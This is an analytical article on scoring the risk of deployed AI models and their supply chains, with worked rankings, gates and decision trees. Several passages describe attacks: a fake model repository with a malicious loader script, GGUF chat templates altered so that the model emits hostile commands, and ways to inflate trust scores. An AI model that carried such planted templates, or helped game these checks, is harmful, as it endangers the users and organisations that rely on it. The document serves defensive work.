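| Publisher | No credit | Open-OSS was not an established company |
| Age | Lower | New repository |
| Python files | Lower | The malicious script, loader.py |
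| Example code | Probably lower | Commands for running the script |
| Author's name | Unclear | "Open-OSS" only partly resembles "OpenAI" |

Averaging makes it easy for popularity to cancel out the warnings. Suppose, for illustration, the four categories count equally and every factor runs from 0 to 10. Popularity and security have five factors each, so one factor in either category can move the final score by at most 10 ÷ 5 × 0.25 = 0.5 points. High marks for downloads and likes could add up to 1 point, as much as the Python file and the example code could take away. A heavy enough weight on security would prevent this, but customers cannot check whether Endor Labs uses one.

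OpenAI had released the real model only in late April, so age would not have helped users tell it from the fake. The useful evidence was a famous model's name on an unknown account and the presence of a Python script. A user who read the separate factors might have noticed the two together, but a total score would have hidden them.

### Downloads and likes as evidence

Download counts are more reliable for established models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) acknowledges that bots, automated tests and repeated downloads inflate Hugging Face's figures, especially for small models. A large company that keeps its own copy may count as only one download. Even so, the counts correlate strongly with all the other usage data the researchers could find. Their comparison concerns broad trends among models, so it doesn't show that a sudden rise in one repository's count reflects real use.

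Long use gives more people a chance to notice a problem. But distilbert-student is widely downloaded, and the reason for its scanner warning is still unclear. Popularity also makes a model a more attractive target. If an attacker hijacked its publisher's account, the old downloads would still count toward the new files' score.

Popularity also overlaps with documentation, so a score that rewards both downloads and detailed model cards partly counts the same thing twice. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 Hugging Face models collected in February 2026 and reports an AUC of 0.861 for predicting high downloads from features such as the model card's length and number of code blocks. This means the prediction would rank a random popular model above a random less popular one about 86 per cent of the time.

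Most of the 18 popular cards the researchers read also contained code. Endor Labs lowers a model's security score if its card includes example code, because that code could be malicious. The fake Privacy Filter shows that the danger is real, but the deduction also penalises many honest publishers for explaining how to use their models.

### A malicious GGUF file on its own

Suppose a repository contains only a short model card and one GGUF file with an altered chat template, like those of November 2026. Again, this is an interpretation of the criteria, not a score from Endor Labs.

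The security factors concern safetensors, pickle, Keras, executable and Python files, so the GGUF file would probably not affect the security score. The repository needs no custom code to load the model. The attacker can also leave example code out of the model card, since the template makes the model show the hostile command itself. An author name such as Mir2k does not resemble the name of any major provider. Mir2k used the well-known name "Qwen" in one model's title, but Endor Labs' criterion compares only author names.

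The model would get low marks in the other categories because it is new, has few downloads and comes from an unknown publisher. Many legitimate GGUF conversions have the same disadvantages. The attacker could also raise the operational score by declaring a base model and a permissive licence.

Nemotron 3 Nano would gain security points for using safetensors but lose them for custom code and probably for the example code in its instructions. On a simple count of factors, it would get a worse security score than the malicious GGUF file.

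Endor Labs' method would do better with six other repositories that HiddenLayer linked to the fake Privacy Filter. Five had "GGUF" in their names, but all six contained a malicious loader.py, which, unlike an altered template, is visible in a list of file names.

### Whether composite scores predict harm

No published study appears to compare Endor Labs' scores with real incidents. The nearest evidence concerns OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that rates the security practices of ordinary software projects. It runs 18 checks, such as whether someone reviews code changes and whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities, and scores each from 0 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average in which a critical-risk check counts four times as much as a low-risk one.

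Results from 2022 conflict. The software company Sonatype trained a model on the Scorecard checks of 12,786 Java projects, and OpenSSF (2022) reports that the model correctly labelled projects as vulnerable or not 78 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on the sample, because if 78 per cent of the projects had no known flaws, labelling every project safe would have been just as accurate. The model also combined the checks in its own way, so its accuracy is not evidence for Scorecard's published total.

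*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) tested the total on 2,422 packages from PyPI and npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Each extra point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The total explained only 4 per cent of the variation, and models that used the separate practices explained at most 12 per cent. The researchers suspect that popularity distorts the result, because people search harder for flaws in widely used software. Their sample also included only packages with reported vulnerabilities, so it could not show whether good practices keep a package free of them.

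Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, found the opposite in 146,951 npm repositories. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in dependencies. They paired repositories that scored above the median with lower-scoring ones of similar age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. The high scorers had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities on average, compared with a mean of 16.4 and a median of one across all repositories.

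The size of this effect is uncertain. In a separate regression, Zahan and Williams interpret a coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but in that type of model it would normally mean about 75 per cent fewer. Their matched comparison also found that high-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies; the average was about three years. Only about 22,000 packages had the data for this comparison.

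Part of the link between scores and vulnerabilities may be circular. One Scorecard check counts open vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams do not make clear whether they removed it from the total. For a typical npm repository, where only ten checks give a result, ten or more open vulnerabilities would lower the total by about 1.3 points through that check alone. That is a large difference when about 90 per cent of the repositories scored 3.6 or less.

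Even a sound link between Scorecard and vulnerabilities would support a model score only indirectly. The studies measure known flaws, most of which are accidental, whereas Apostolopoulos considers deliberately malicious models the main danger. Good development practices should reduce mistakes, but an attacker can imitate those practices or take over a project that already follows them.

Scores for ordinary software are also less well validated than they appear. Albrecht and Reitmann compared their index with Scorecard on 92 popular PyPI packages and found a moderate correlation of 0.396. They used Scorecard as a stand-in for ground truth, partly because of the 78 per cent figure, and they warn against reading their index as a probability of safety. Sonatype also sells a Safety Rating based on known vulnerabilities. Magill, in *How Is the Sonatype Safety Rating Determined*, reports that 88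 per cent of projects rated below 5 have known vulnerabilities, but this does not show how well the rating predicts undiscovered ones.

A proper test of Endor Labs' score would compare the scores malicious models had before anyone discovered they were malicious with the scores of harmless models of similar age. If the score were useful for setting priorities, most of the malicious models would fall in the lowest-scoring tenth, compared with about one in ten by chance.

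### RiskRubric and tests of behaviour

RiskRubric, a free service from the Cloud Security Alliance and several security companies, instead combines public information with automated red-teaming, in which software sends a model hostile prompts and examines the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025) lists six areas: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. ReversingLabs explains that models receive grades from A to F.

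These tests can reveal that a model is easily manipulated by hostile prompts, which Endor Labs' criteria do not measure. But RiskRubric covers hundreds of models, not hundreds of thousands. Its grade for a well-known model also does not apply to a stranger's GGUF copy with a different template, and testing that copy would probably miss a rare trigger.

The second version extends the method to AI agents. SecurityBrief lists six areas for it, with "Excessive Agency" in place of reputation. Excessive agency affects how much damage a system could do, which the five signals mostly leave out.

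### Raising a score without reducing risk

Publishers can improve most of Endor Labs' factors without making a model any safer.

| Action | Category it should raise | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buy downloads and likes | Popularity | None |
| Link an unrelated paper | Popularity, unless someone checks the link | None |
| Open discussions about the model | Activity | None |
| Copy a well-documented model's card | Operational integrity | None |
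| Move example code to another website | Security | None, if users run the same code |
| Add safetensors files but keep the pickle | Security | Little, since some users will still load the pickle |
| Replace the pickle with safetensors | Security | Removes code that runs when the weights load |

Discussion posts may take the least effort of these. Activity has only two factors, so under the invented equal weights each is worth up to 10 ÷ 2 × 0.25 = 1.25 points. A few posts could then outweigh two security deductions. As with the OWASP completeness score, a publisher can also gain points for filling in details that nobody verifies.

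Scorecard has a similar weakness. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, give the formula for its check of whether a project is active:

mark = 10 × (commits + issue activities in the past 90 days) ÷ (90 ÷ 7), up to a maximum of 10

Thirteen commits are enough for full marks. The formula does not depend on what the commits change or how far apart they are, so a maintainer could get full marks with 13 trivial edits in one afternoon. The project must be at least 90 days old, but an attacker can create it and wait.

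A publisher's reputation and a model's age are harder to fake than likes, but an attacker who hijacks an established account gets both. If the attacker then replaced only the safetensors weights and kept the file names, none of Endor Labs' listed factors would change.

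## A worked ranking of five deployed models

The following example scores five invented models on each signal from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It has no hidden weights, unlike Endor Labs' score.

| Model | Format | Signature | Provenance | Scans | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed vendor model on old software | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2. Unsigned safetensors fine-tune | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
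| 3. In-house signed pickle, never scanned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4. Community GGUF file | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5. Safetensors with repository code | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The orderings within each signal give only ranks, so assigning numbers takes further judgement. For example, repository code can do anything a pickle can, so Model 5's format value of 0.7 is defensible only because reviewers can read Python more easily than a pickle's instructions.

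The composite score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

score = w₁ × format + w₂ × signature + w₃ × provenance + w₄ × scans + w₅ × dependencies

### How the order changes with the weights

With equal weights, each signal counts for 0.2. An organisation mainly worried about impostors and poisoned data might give more weight to signatures and provenance ("origin first" below). One mainly worried about code that runs when a model is loaded might give more weight to format and scans ("code first"). The riskiest model is in first place.

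| Model | Equal weights | Origin first (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15) | Code first (0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 (5th) | 0.255 (5th) | 0.19 (5th) |
| 2 | 0.36 (4th) | 0.495 (3rd) | 0.225 (4th) |
| 3 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.34 (4th) | 0.74 (1st) |
| 4 | 0.50 (3rd) | 0.615 (2nd) | 0.41 (3rd) |
| 5 | 0.56 (1st) | 0.625 (1st) | 0.51 (2nd) |

Model 3 moves between first and fourth place although its files stay the same. It has the worst possible values for format and scans and the best for signature and provenance, so its score depends almost entirely on which pair is given more weight.

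Much smaller changes also matter. Starting from equal weights, moving 2.3 percentage points from signatures to scans puts Model 3 first, while moving 1.3 points from scans to signatures puts it third. The order of the top three therefore depends on whether signatures get 17 or 22 per cent of the weight, and few people could say which is right.

Models 4 and 5 are each at least as bad as Model 2 on every signal, so no set of weights can rank Model 2 above either of them. The order within each of the other eight pairs depends on the weights.

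The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, describes a way to test this. An analyst draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, divides the weights by their total, recalculates the scores and repeats the process 10,000 times. Comparing two models requires only simple geometry, not a simulation. Model 5 scores above Model 3 for only 59 per cent of such weightings. Model 1 was last in all three columns above, yet it scores above Model 2 for 26 per cent of the weightings.

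The handbook also describes ways to choose weights. In one, each expert receives a fixed number of points and gives more of them to the indicators that seem more important, which works for up to about 10 or 12 indicators. This would record the security team's opinions but not show whether they are right, and nobody has published the incident data needed to check them.

### When a value is missing

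Suppose Model 4's scan result is unknown. With equal weights, its other four values contribute 0.42 and the scan adds between 0 and 0.2, so its score lies between 0.42 and 0.62, and its rank could be anywhere from third to first. Common ways of filling in the missing result give different answers within that range.

| Treatment of the missing scan | Value used | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a clean result | 0 | 0.42 | 3rd |
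| Use the average of the other four models | 0.375 | 0.495 | 3rd |
| Use the midpoint | 0.5 | 0.52 | Joint 2nd |
| Leave the signal out and average the rest | None | 0.525 | 2nd |
| Assume the worst | 1 | 0.62 | 1st |

If a missing scan counts as clean, a team can improve its model's rank by not scanning it. If it counts as the worst result, teams have a reason to scan, but models behind a provider's API rank as the riskiest because customers can't inspect them. With a provenance value of 0.5 and four blanks, such a model could score anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90, so its score would mostly reflect the rule for blanks.

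The OECD advises analysts to measure how reliable each filled-in value is and to publish ranks with their uncertainty bounds. For Model 4, "first to third, scan missing" is more useful than any of the five scores because readers can also see that running the scan would narrow the range.

Model 3 has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Its scan value is 1 because it was never scanned. That is the worst value on the scale, the same one a model with a confirmed malicious file would get. If Model 3's scan value is treated as unknown instead, its equal-weight score ranges from 0.32 to 0.52 and its place from fourth to second.

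### Multiplying by consequence

The scores so far leave out how much damage a compromised model could do. Suppose Model 1 is a diagnostic assistant that patients use through a public website, Model 2 screens job applicants, Model 3 runs in an isolated research environment, and Models 4 and 5 help office staff write. An organisation might rate the consequences of a compromise at 5, 3, 1, 2 and 2 respectively, and multiply each model's equal-weight score by its rating.

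| Model | Score | Consequence | Product | Place by score | Place by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 5 | 1.30 | 5th | 1st |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3 | 1.08 | 4th | 3rd |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 | 2nd | 5th |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 3rd | 4th |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2 | 1.12 | 1st | 2nd |

Model 1 moves from last to first. The product is still sensitive to the weights, though. Model 2 would be first with the origin-first weights, and Model 5 would be first with the code-first weights.

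The consequence ratings have the same weakness as the weights. The organisation may know only that Model 1 matters most, then Model 2, then Models 4 and 5, then Model 3. Ratings of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 would express that order equally well, but Model 1's product would then be 1.04, and it would drop to third. The product also isn't an expected loss, because the score isn't a probability. Model 3's score of 0.52 is twice Model 1's, but Model 3 isn't necessarily twice as likely to be compromised.

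Multiplying likelihood by consequence resembles a risk matrix, a table that sets likelihood against severity and has a priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of such tables and found four kinds of problem:

- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix may compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and without ambiguity, because very different risks can share a cell.
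- **Errors.** A matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.
- **Poor use of resources.** The categories don't show where money or time would reduce risk most.
- **Ambiguity.** People have to interpret the categories, and two users may give the same risks opposite ratings.

The second problem is worst when likelier hazards tend to be less severe. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in that case, because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose hazard A has a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.1, and hazard B has 0.4 for both. The expected loss is 0.07 for A and 0.16 for B. If the matrix divides each axis into low and high at 0.5, A is high on likelihood and B is low on both axes. The matrix therefore gives A the higher priority, although B's expected loss is more than twice as large.

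The five models follow this pattern, with a correlation of −0.92 between their scores and consequences. If the product of the two is the right measure, ranking by score alone puts only three of the ten pairs in the right order, whereas a random ranking would get five right on average. Many organisations probably resemble this example, since they tend to choose suppliers most carefully for their most important systems and use odd downloads mainly for experiments. Reviewers who relied on a score that ignores consequences would then focus on the models that matter least.

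### What the sum assumes

A weighted sum lets a good score on one signal offset a bad score on another. The OECD explains that the weights work as exchange rates, although most people choose them as measures of importance. With equal weights, a fully verified signature exactly offsets a pickle loaded without restrictions.

That exchange is sometimes reasonable. Model 3's file format determines what an attacker could do with the file, and the signature makes the file harder to change. Only someone who can sign for the organisation, or alter the model before signing, could exploit the pickle. Model 1's signature does nothing about a flaw in the loading software, but the sum gives it the same credit.

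It also assumes that equal steps mean equal changes in risk. An improvement from 1 to 0.9 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0, and a change of 0.1 in provenance counts as much as a change of 0.1 in dependencies. The underlying orderings don't support this assumption. If Model 5's format value were 0.35 instead of 0.7, repository code would still rank between GGUF and an unrestricted pickle, but the model's equal-weight score would fall to 0.49 and the model would drop from first to third.

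Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices, including arithmetic on ordered categories and the neglect of uncertainty. He concludes that organisations should avoid risk matrices and use fully quantitative methods. Cox advises only using them with caution and carefully explaining the judgements inside them. A fully quantitative ranking would need the probability that someone has tampered with each model. With so few confirmed cases of tampering, most organisations would be inventing those probabilities too, so Cox's advice is more practical here.

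Third, the sum assumes that the signals are independent. A publisher that doesn't sign its models may also document them poorly, in which case the score penalises one habit twice. Among the five models, signature and provenance have a correlation of 0.81, though five invented cases can only illustrate the problem. The OECD warns against automatically cutting the weights of correlated indicators, because they may still measure different things. Signature and provenance measure different things, since a signed model can have an undocumented base model.

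The importance of one signal can also depend on another. A missing scan is much more serious for a pickle file than for a safetensors file, but it adds the same 0.2 to both scores. Changing the weights can't fix this, because each weight applies to only one signal.

### Taking the worst signal

The simplest way to stop good signals from hiding bad ones is to score each model by its worst value. Models 2, 3, 4 and 5 each have a 1 on at least one signal, so they tie for highest risk, and Model 1 comes last with 0.8. This rule discards nearly all the information in the scores. It also treats a missing signature on a safetensors file as equal to an unscanned, unrestricted pickle.

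Comparing second-worst values, then third-worst, breaks the tie and gives the order 3, 5, 4, 2, 1. A geometric mean, which the OECD suggests for reducing compensation, would leave the same four models tied because it multiplies the safety values (1 minus each risk value), so any model with a risk value of 1 gets zero.

The OECD also describes a voting method that uses only the order of the models on each signal. For each pair of models, the analyst counts the signals on which each is worse, and the model with the higher count ranks as riskier. Model 3 is worse than Model 5 on format, scans and dependencies, so it ranks as riskier by three signals to two. It also ranks as riskier than Models 2 and 4 by three to two, and ties with Model 1. Models 4 and 5 tie with each other and rank as riskier than Models 1 and 2, and Model 2 ranks as riskier than Model 1. From most to least risky, the order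 is Model 3, Models 4 and 5 together, Model 2, then Model 1.

This avoids assuming equal steps, but a narrow difference now counts as much as a wide one, and each signal still needs a weight. The full method also compares all possible orders of the models, which means 120 orders for five models and more than 3.6 million for ten.

### Gates before ranking

A gate is a pass-or-fail requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset. Applying gates to the five models requires facts that their values don't include. Suppose Model 1's server uses a package with a known flaw, and instructions for exploiting the flaw are public, but nobody has reported a real attack. Model 3's server loads the pickle without restrictions. Nobody has compared Model 4's chat template with the original publisher's. Reviewers have read Model 5's repository code and pinned the version they read.

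| Gate | Models that fail |
|---|---|
| The deployed files match an approved version, and no signature check has failed | None |
| Someone has read or scanned everything that can run code on loading | 3 |
| Someone has read the chat template that the server uses | 4 |
| The server reaches no known flaw with a published attack | 1 |

Model 5 passes every gate but ranks as the riskiest under equal weights, because its score counts a missing signature and code that reviewers have since read. Model 1 ranks as the safest despite failing one gate, because its good values on other factors offset a flaw that an outsider could exploit today.

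Staff can also use the failures to decide what to fix. Model 1 needs an update, Model 3 needs a scan and a safer format, and Model 4 needs a comparison of two short scripts. Model 1's update is the most urgent repair of the five, but if it lowers the model's dependency value to 0.1, the equal-weight score falls only modestly, from 0.26 to 0.12.

If 30 of an organisation's 40 models fail a gate, staff still need to rank those 30. Ranking failures by consequence is reasonable, and here puts Model 1 first, then Model 4, then Model 3. A gate that blocks too much legitimate work will also lead staff to grant exceptions, and it has no effect if every model gets one. For example, a rule that all models must have a signature would fail Models 2, 4 and 5, even though most honest publishers don't sign their models.

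### Ordered levels

Levels replace the number with an action. A simple version has four levels, and each model gets the first one whose description fits.

| Level | When it applies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A file is confirmed malicious, or attackers are using a flaw that the server reaches | None |
| Fix this week | An outsider could run code on the server by a published method | 1 |
| Check this month | A check that nobody has done could reveal hostile content | 3, 4 |
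| Watch | Neither a known attack nor an unfinished check | 2, 5 |

Model 3 is in the third level because an outsider would first have to get a hostile file into the organisation's own store and have it signed. A reviewer could disagree with that placement, but would be arguing about the attack rather than whether a weight should be 0.15 or 0.2.

Grouping scores into levels hides differences between models. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) scored 13 open-source AI agents for risk on a scale of 100. One fell in the "high" band and none in "critical" or "low", so nearly all had the same label. They also compared their main scoring rule with a second one, found a rank correlation of 0.73, and concluded that the boundaries between bands need to be calibrated. With a correlation of that size, a model can still move far in the ranking. The equal and origin-first rankings of the five models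 have a correlation of 0.70, and Model 3 differs by two places between them.

### The SSVC decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is an established system of ordered levels for software flaws. It comes from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In the version for organisations that install patches, CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, the user answers four questions:

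- Is there a known attack: none, a public method, or active use?
- How exposed is the system: small, controlled or open?
- Can attackers automate the attack, up to and including the break-in?
- How severe would the effect on people and on the organisation's mission be: low, medium, high or very high?

A table assigns one of four priorities to each of the 72 combinations of answers. "Immediate" can mean pausing normal operations to apply the fix. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Defer" means not acting for now, though CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* notes that many organisations will want to fix these flaws eventually, perhaps within 90 days.

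SSVC ranks patches on particular systems, so only Model 1 fits it properly. The table below applies it to the other models by treating each one's main weakness as though it were a vulnerability. The consequence ratings of 5, 3, 2 and 1 become very high, high, medium and low, and the answer to SSVC's question about automation is "no" for every model.

| Model | Known attack | Exposure | Impact | Priority |
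|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flaw in old software | Public method | Open | Very high | Out-of-cycle |
| 2. Missing signature | None | Controlled | High | Scheduled |
| 3. Unrestricted pickle | Public method | Small | Low | Defer |
| 4. Unread chat template | Public method | Controlled | Medium | Scheduled |
| 5. Repository code | Public method | Controlled | Medium | Scheduled |

SSVC ranks Model 1 first without any multiplication. Its priority would rise to immediate if attackers began using the flaw, and drop to scheduled if the organisation restricted access to the website.

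The result for Model 3 is less convincing, because its scan would take seconds and deferring it might leave hostile code running for months. SSVC assumes that the user knows what the flaw is and has a fix to install, but much of the work on a model's supply chain is finding out whether anything is wrong. The ranking is also coarse, since 42 of the 72 combinations lead to "scheduled".

US federal agencies now have to use a similar table. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, bases the urgency of updates on exposure, known exploitation, automation and technical impact. According to CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, each question has two answers, and the 16 combinations lead to deadlines between three days and the next major upgrade. If Model 1's flaw would give an attacker full control, an agency would have 14 days to fix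 it. If CISA listed the flaw as exploited, the deadline would be three days, and staff would have to check whether someone had already broken in. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for the US government, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026.

The directive's table sets no deadline for a missing signature, an unread template or an unscanned pickle file. An organisation can use the table for the dependency signal but needs its own rules for the other four.

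### A published score with context

Some published scores try to include the deployment in a single number. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 kinds of AI failure, one of which is supply-chain attack through a pretrained model. They rate likelihood (L) and impact (I) up to 5 and convert them to a severity U, then add five ratings for the system's context:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

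score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the use, G is the level of regulation and oversight, T is the technical exposure, E is the reach of the deployment, and R is the risk left after safeguards. Supply-chain attack has a likelihood of 2, based on 15 recorded incidents, and an impact of 5, which gives it a severity of 0.699. That severity contributes 0.245 to the score. The context of a general-purpose assistant adds 0.438, for a total of 0.682, or "moderate".

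Muhammad and colleagues also give default context ratings for other uses, four of which apply to the five models. The last column below adapts CORTEX by replacing the fixed likelihood of 2 with five times each model's equal-weight score.

| Model | Use in CORTEX | Points from context | CORTEX score | Score with the model's own signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthcare diagnosis | 0.563 | 0.807 | 0.752 |
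| 2 | Recruitment | 0.530 | 0.775 | 0.761 |
| 3 | Internal research | 0.358 | 0.602 | 0.634 |
| 4 | General assistant | 0.438 | 0.682 | 0.709 |
| 5 | General assistant | 0.438 | 0.682 | 0.722 |

In the published form, the order depends only on how the organisation uses each model. Models 4 and 5 tie despite their different files because CORTEX rates kinds of failure, not individual models. Adding the five signals breaks the tie and puts Model 2 narrowly above Model 1.

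CORTEX adds context to the score, whereas the earlier example multiplied by consequence. As a result, two kinds of failure with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438 for a general-purpose assistant, and even the highest likelihood and impact give only 0.770. No failure of such an assistant can therefore reach the "critical" tier, which starts at 0.85. The oversight rating, G, is also ambiguous. Externally audited policies get a higher value than merely documented ones, so better governance raises an organisation's risk score.

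Muhammad and colleagues test their scores by varying likelihood and impact at random, by only 10 per cent, and recalculating. For ten kinds of failure, the standard deviation was small, between 0.011 and 0.015. But they kept the weights fixed and left other weights to future work, and in the five-model example the weights caused most of the movement.

### A procedure for an organisation

Gates and levels handle urgent problems better than a sum does, but a sum can still help order the remaining models. A workable procedure uses both and shows the uncertainty.

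1. **List the exact versions.** Record each model's files by hash, the program that loads them, its settings and the installed packages.
2. **Record the deployment.** Note what data the model can reach, what actions it can take, who can send it input and how bad a compromise would be.
3. **Mark every gap.** Dutta and Moharir let users enter "unknown", "not applicable" or "inherited" from another record. A scan that nobody has run is unknown, and a chat template for a model without one is not applicable. For each unknown, name the check that would settle it and the person responsible.
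4. **Apply the gates.** Take models with confirmed malicious files offline at once. Deal with other failures in order of consequence, using SSVC or a similar table for known software flaws.
5. **Score the rest under several sets of weights.** Choose the sets before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the one that favours their own model. Replace each unknown with 0 and then with 1.
6. **Report a range of places.** Show the best and worst place each model reached, with its five values and its consequence beside them.
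7. **Choose the next task by what it would change.** A ten-second scan that could move a model four places is worth doing before a week-long code review that could move another by one.

The record below uses the three sets of weights from the example and treats Model 3's missing scan as unknown. It includes the models that failed a gate, to show how little a reader could have learned from their scores.

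| Model | Failed gate | Range of places | Consequence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known flaw with a published attack | 4th to 5th | 5 | Update the software now |
| 4 | Unread chat template | 2nd to 3rd | 2 | Compare it with the original |
| 3 | Unscanned pickle | 1st to 5th | 1 | Scan, then convert on an isolated machine |
| 2 | None | 3rd to 4th | 3 | Test its descent from the named base model |
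| 5 | None | 1st to 2nd | 2 | Read the code again before accepting a new version |

Model 3 could rank anywhere from first to fifth, so its single score of 0.52 was close to meaningless. If the scan is clean (0.1) and the organisation converts the file to safetensors, the model ranks last under all three sets of weights, with the other models unchanged. But the conversion changes the file's hash, so the organisation has to sign the new file or lose the signature value that helped the model rank last.

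A record like this goes out of date, and a yearly review would miss most of the changes that matter. An organisation should rescore a model when any of the following happens:

- A file, template, signer or loading setting changes.
- A scanner that has passed the model gets new rules.
- Someone publishes a flaw in an installed package, or an attack on a flaw already known.
- Researchers find a problem in the base model or a training dataset.
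- The model gains access to new data, tools or users.

Software can detect many of these changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their agents' records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their program identified the type of every one. They designed both the changes and the program, so the perfect result shows only that the program can compare two records. It would not detect a new tool that nobody had recorded, so the organisation should fill in the records from the running system where possible.
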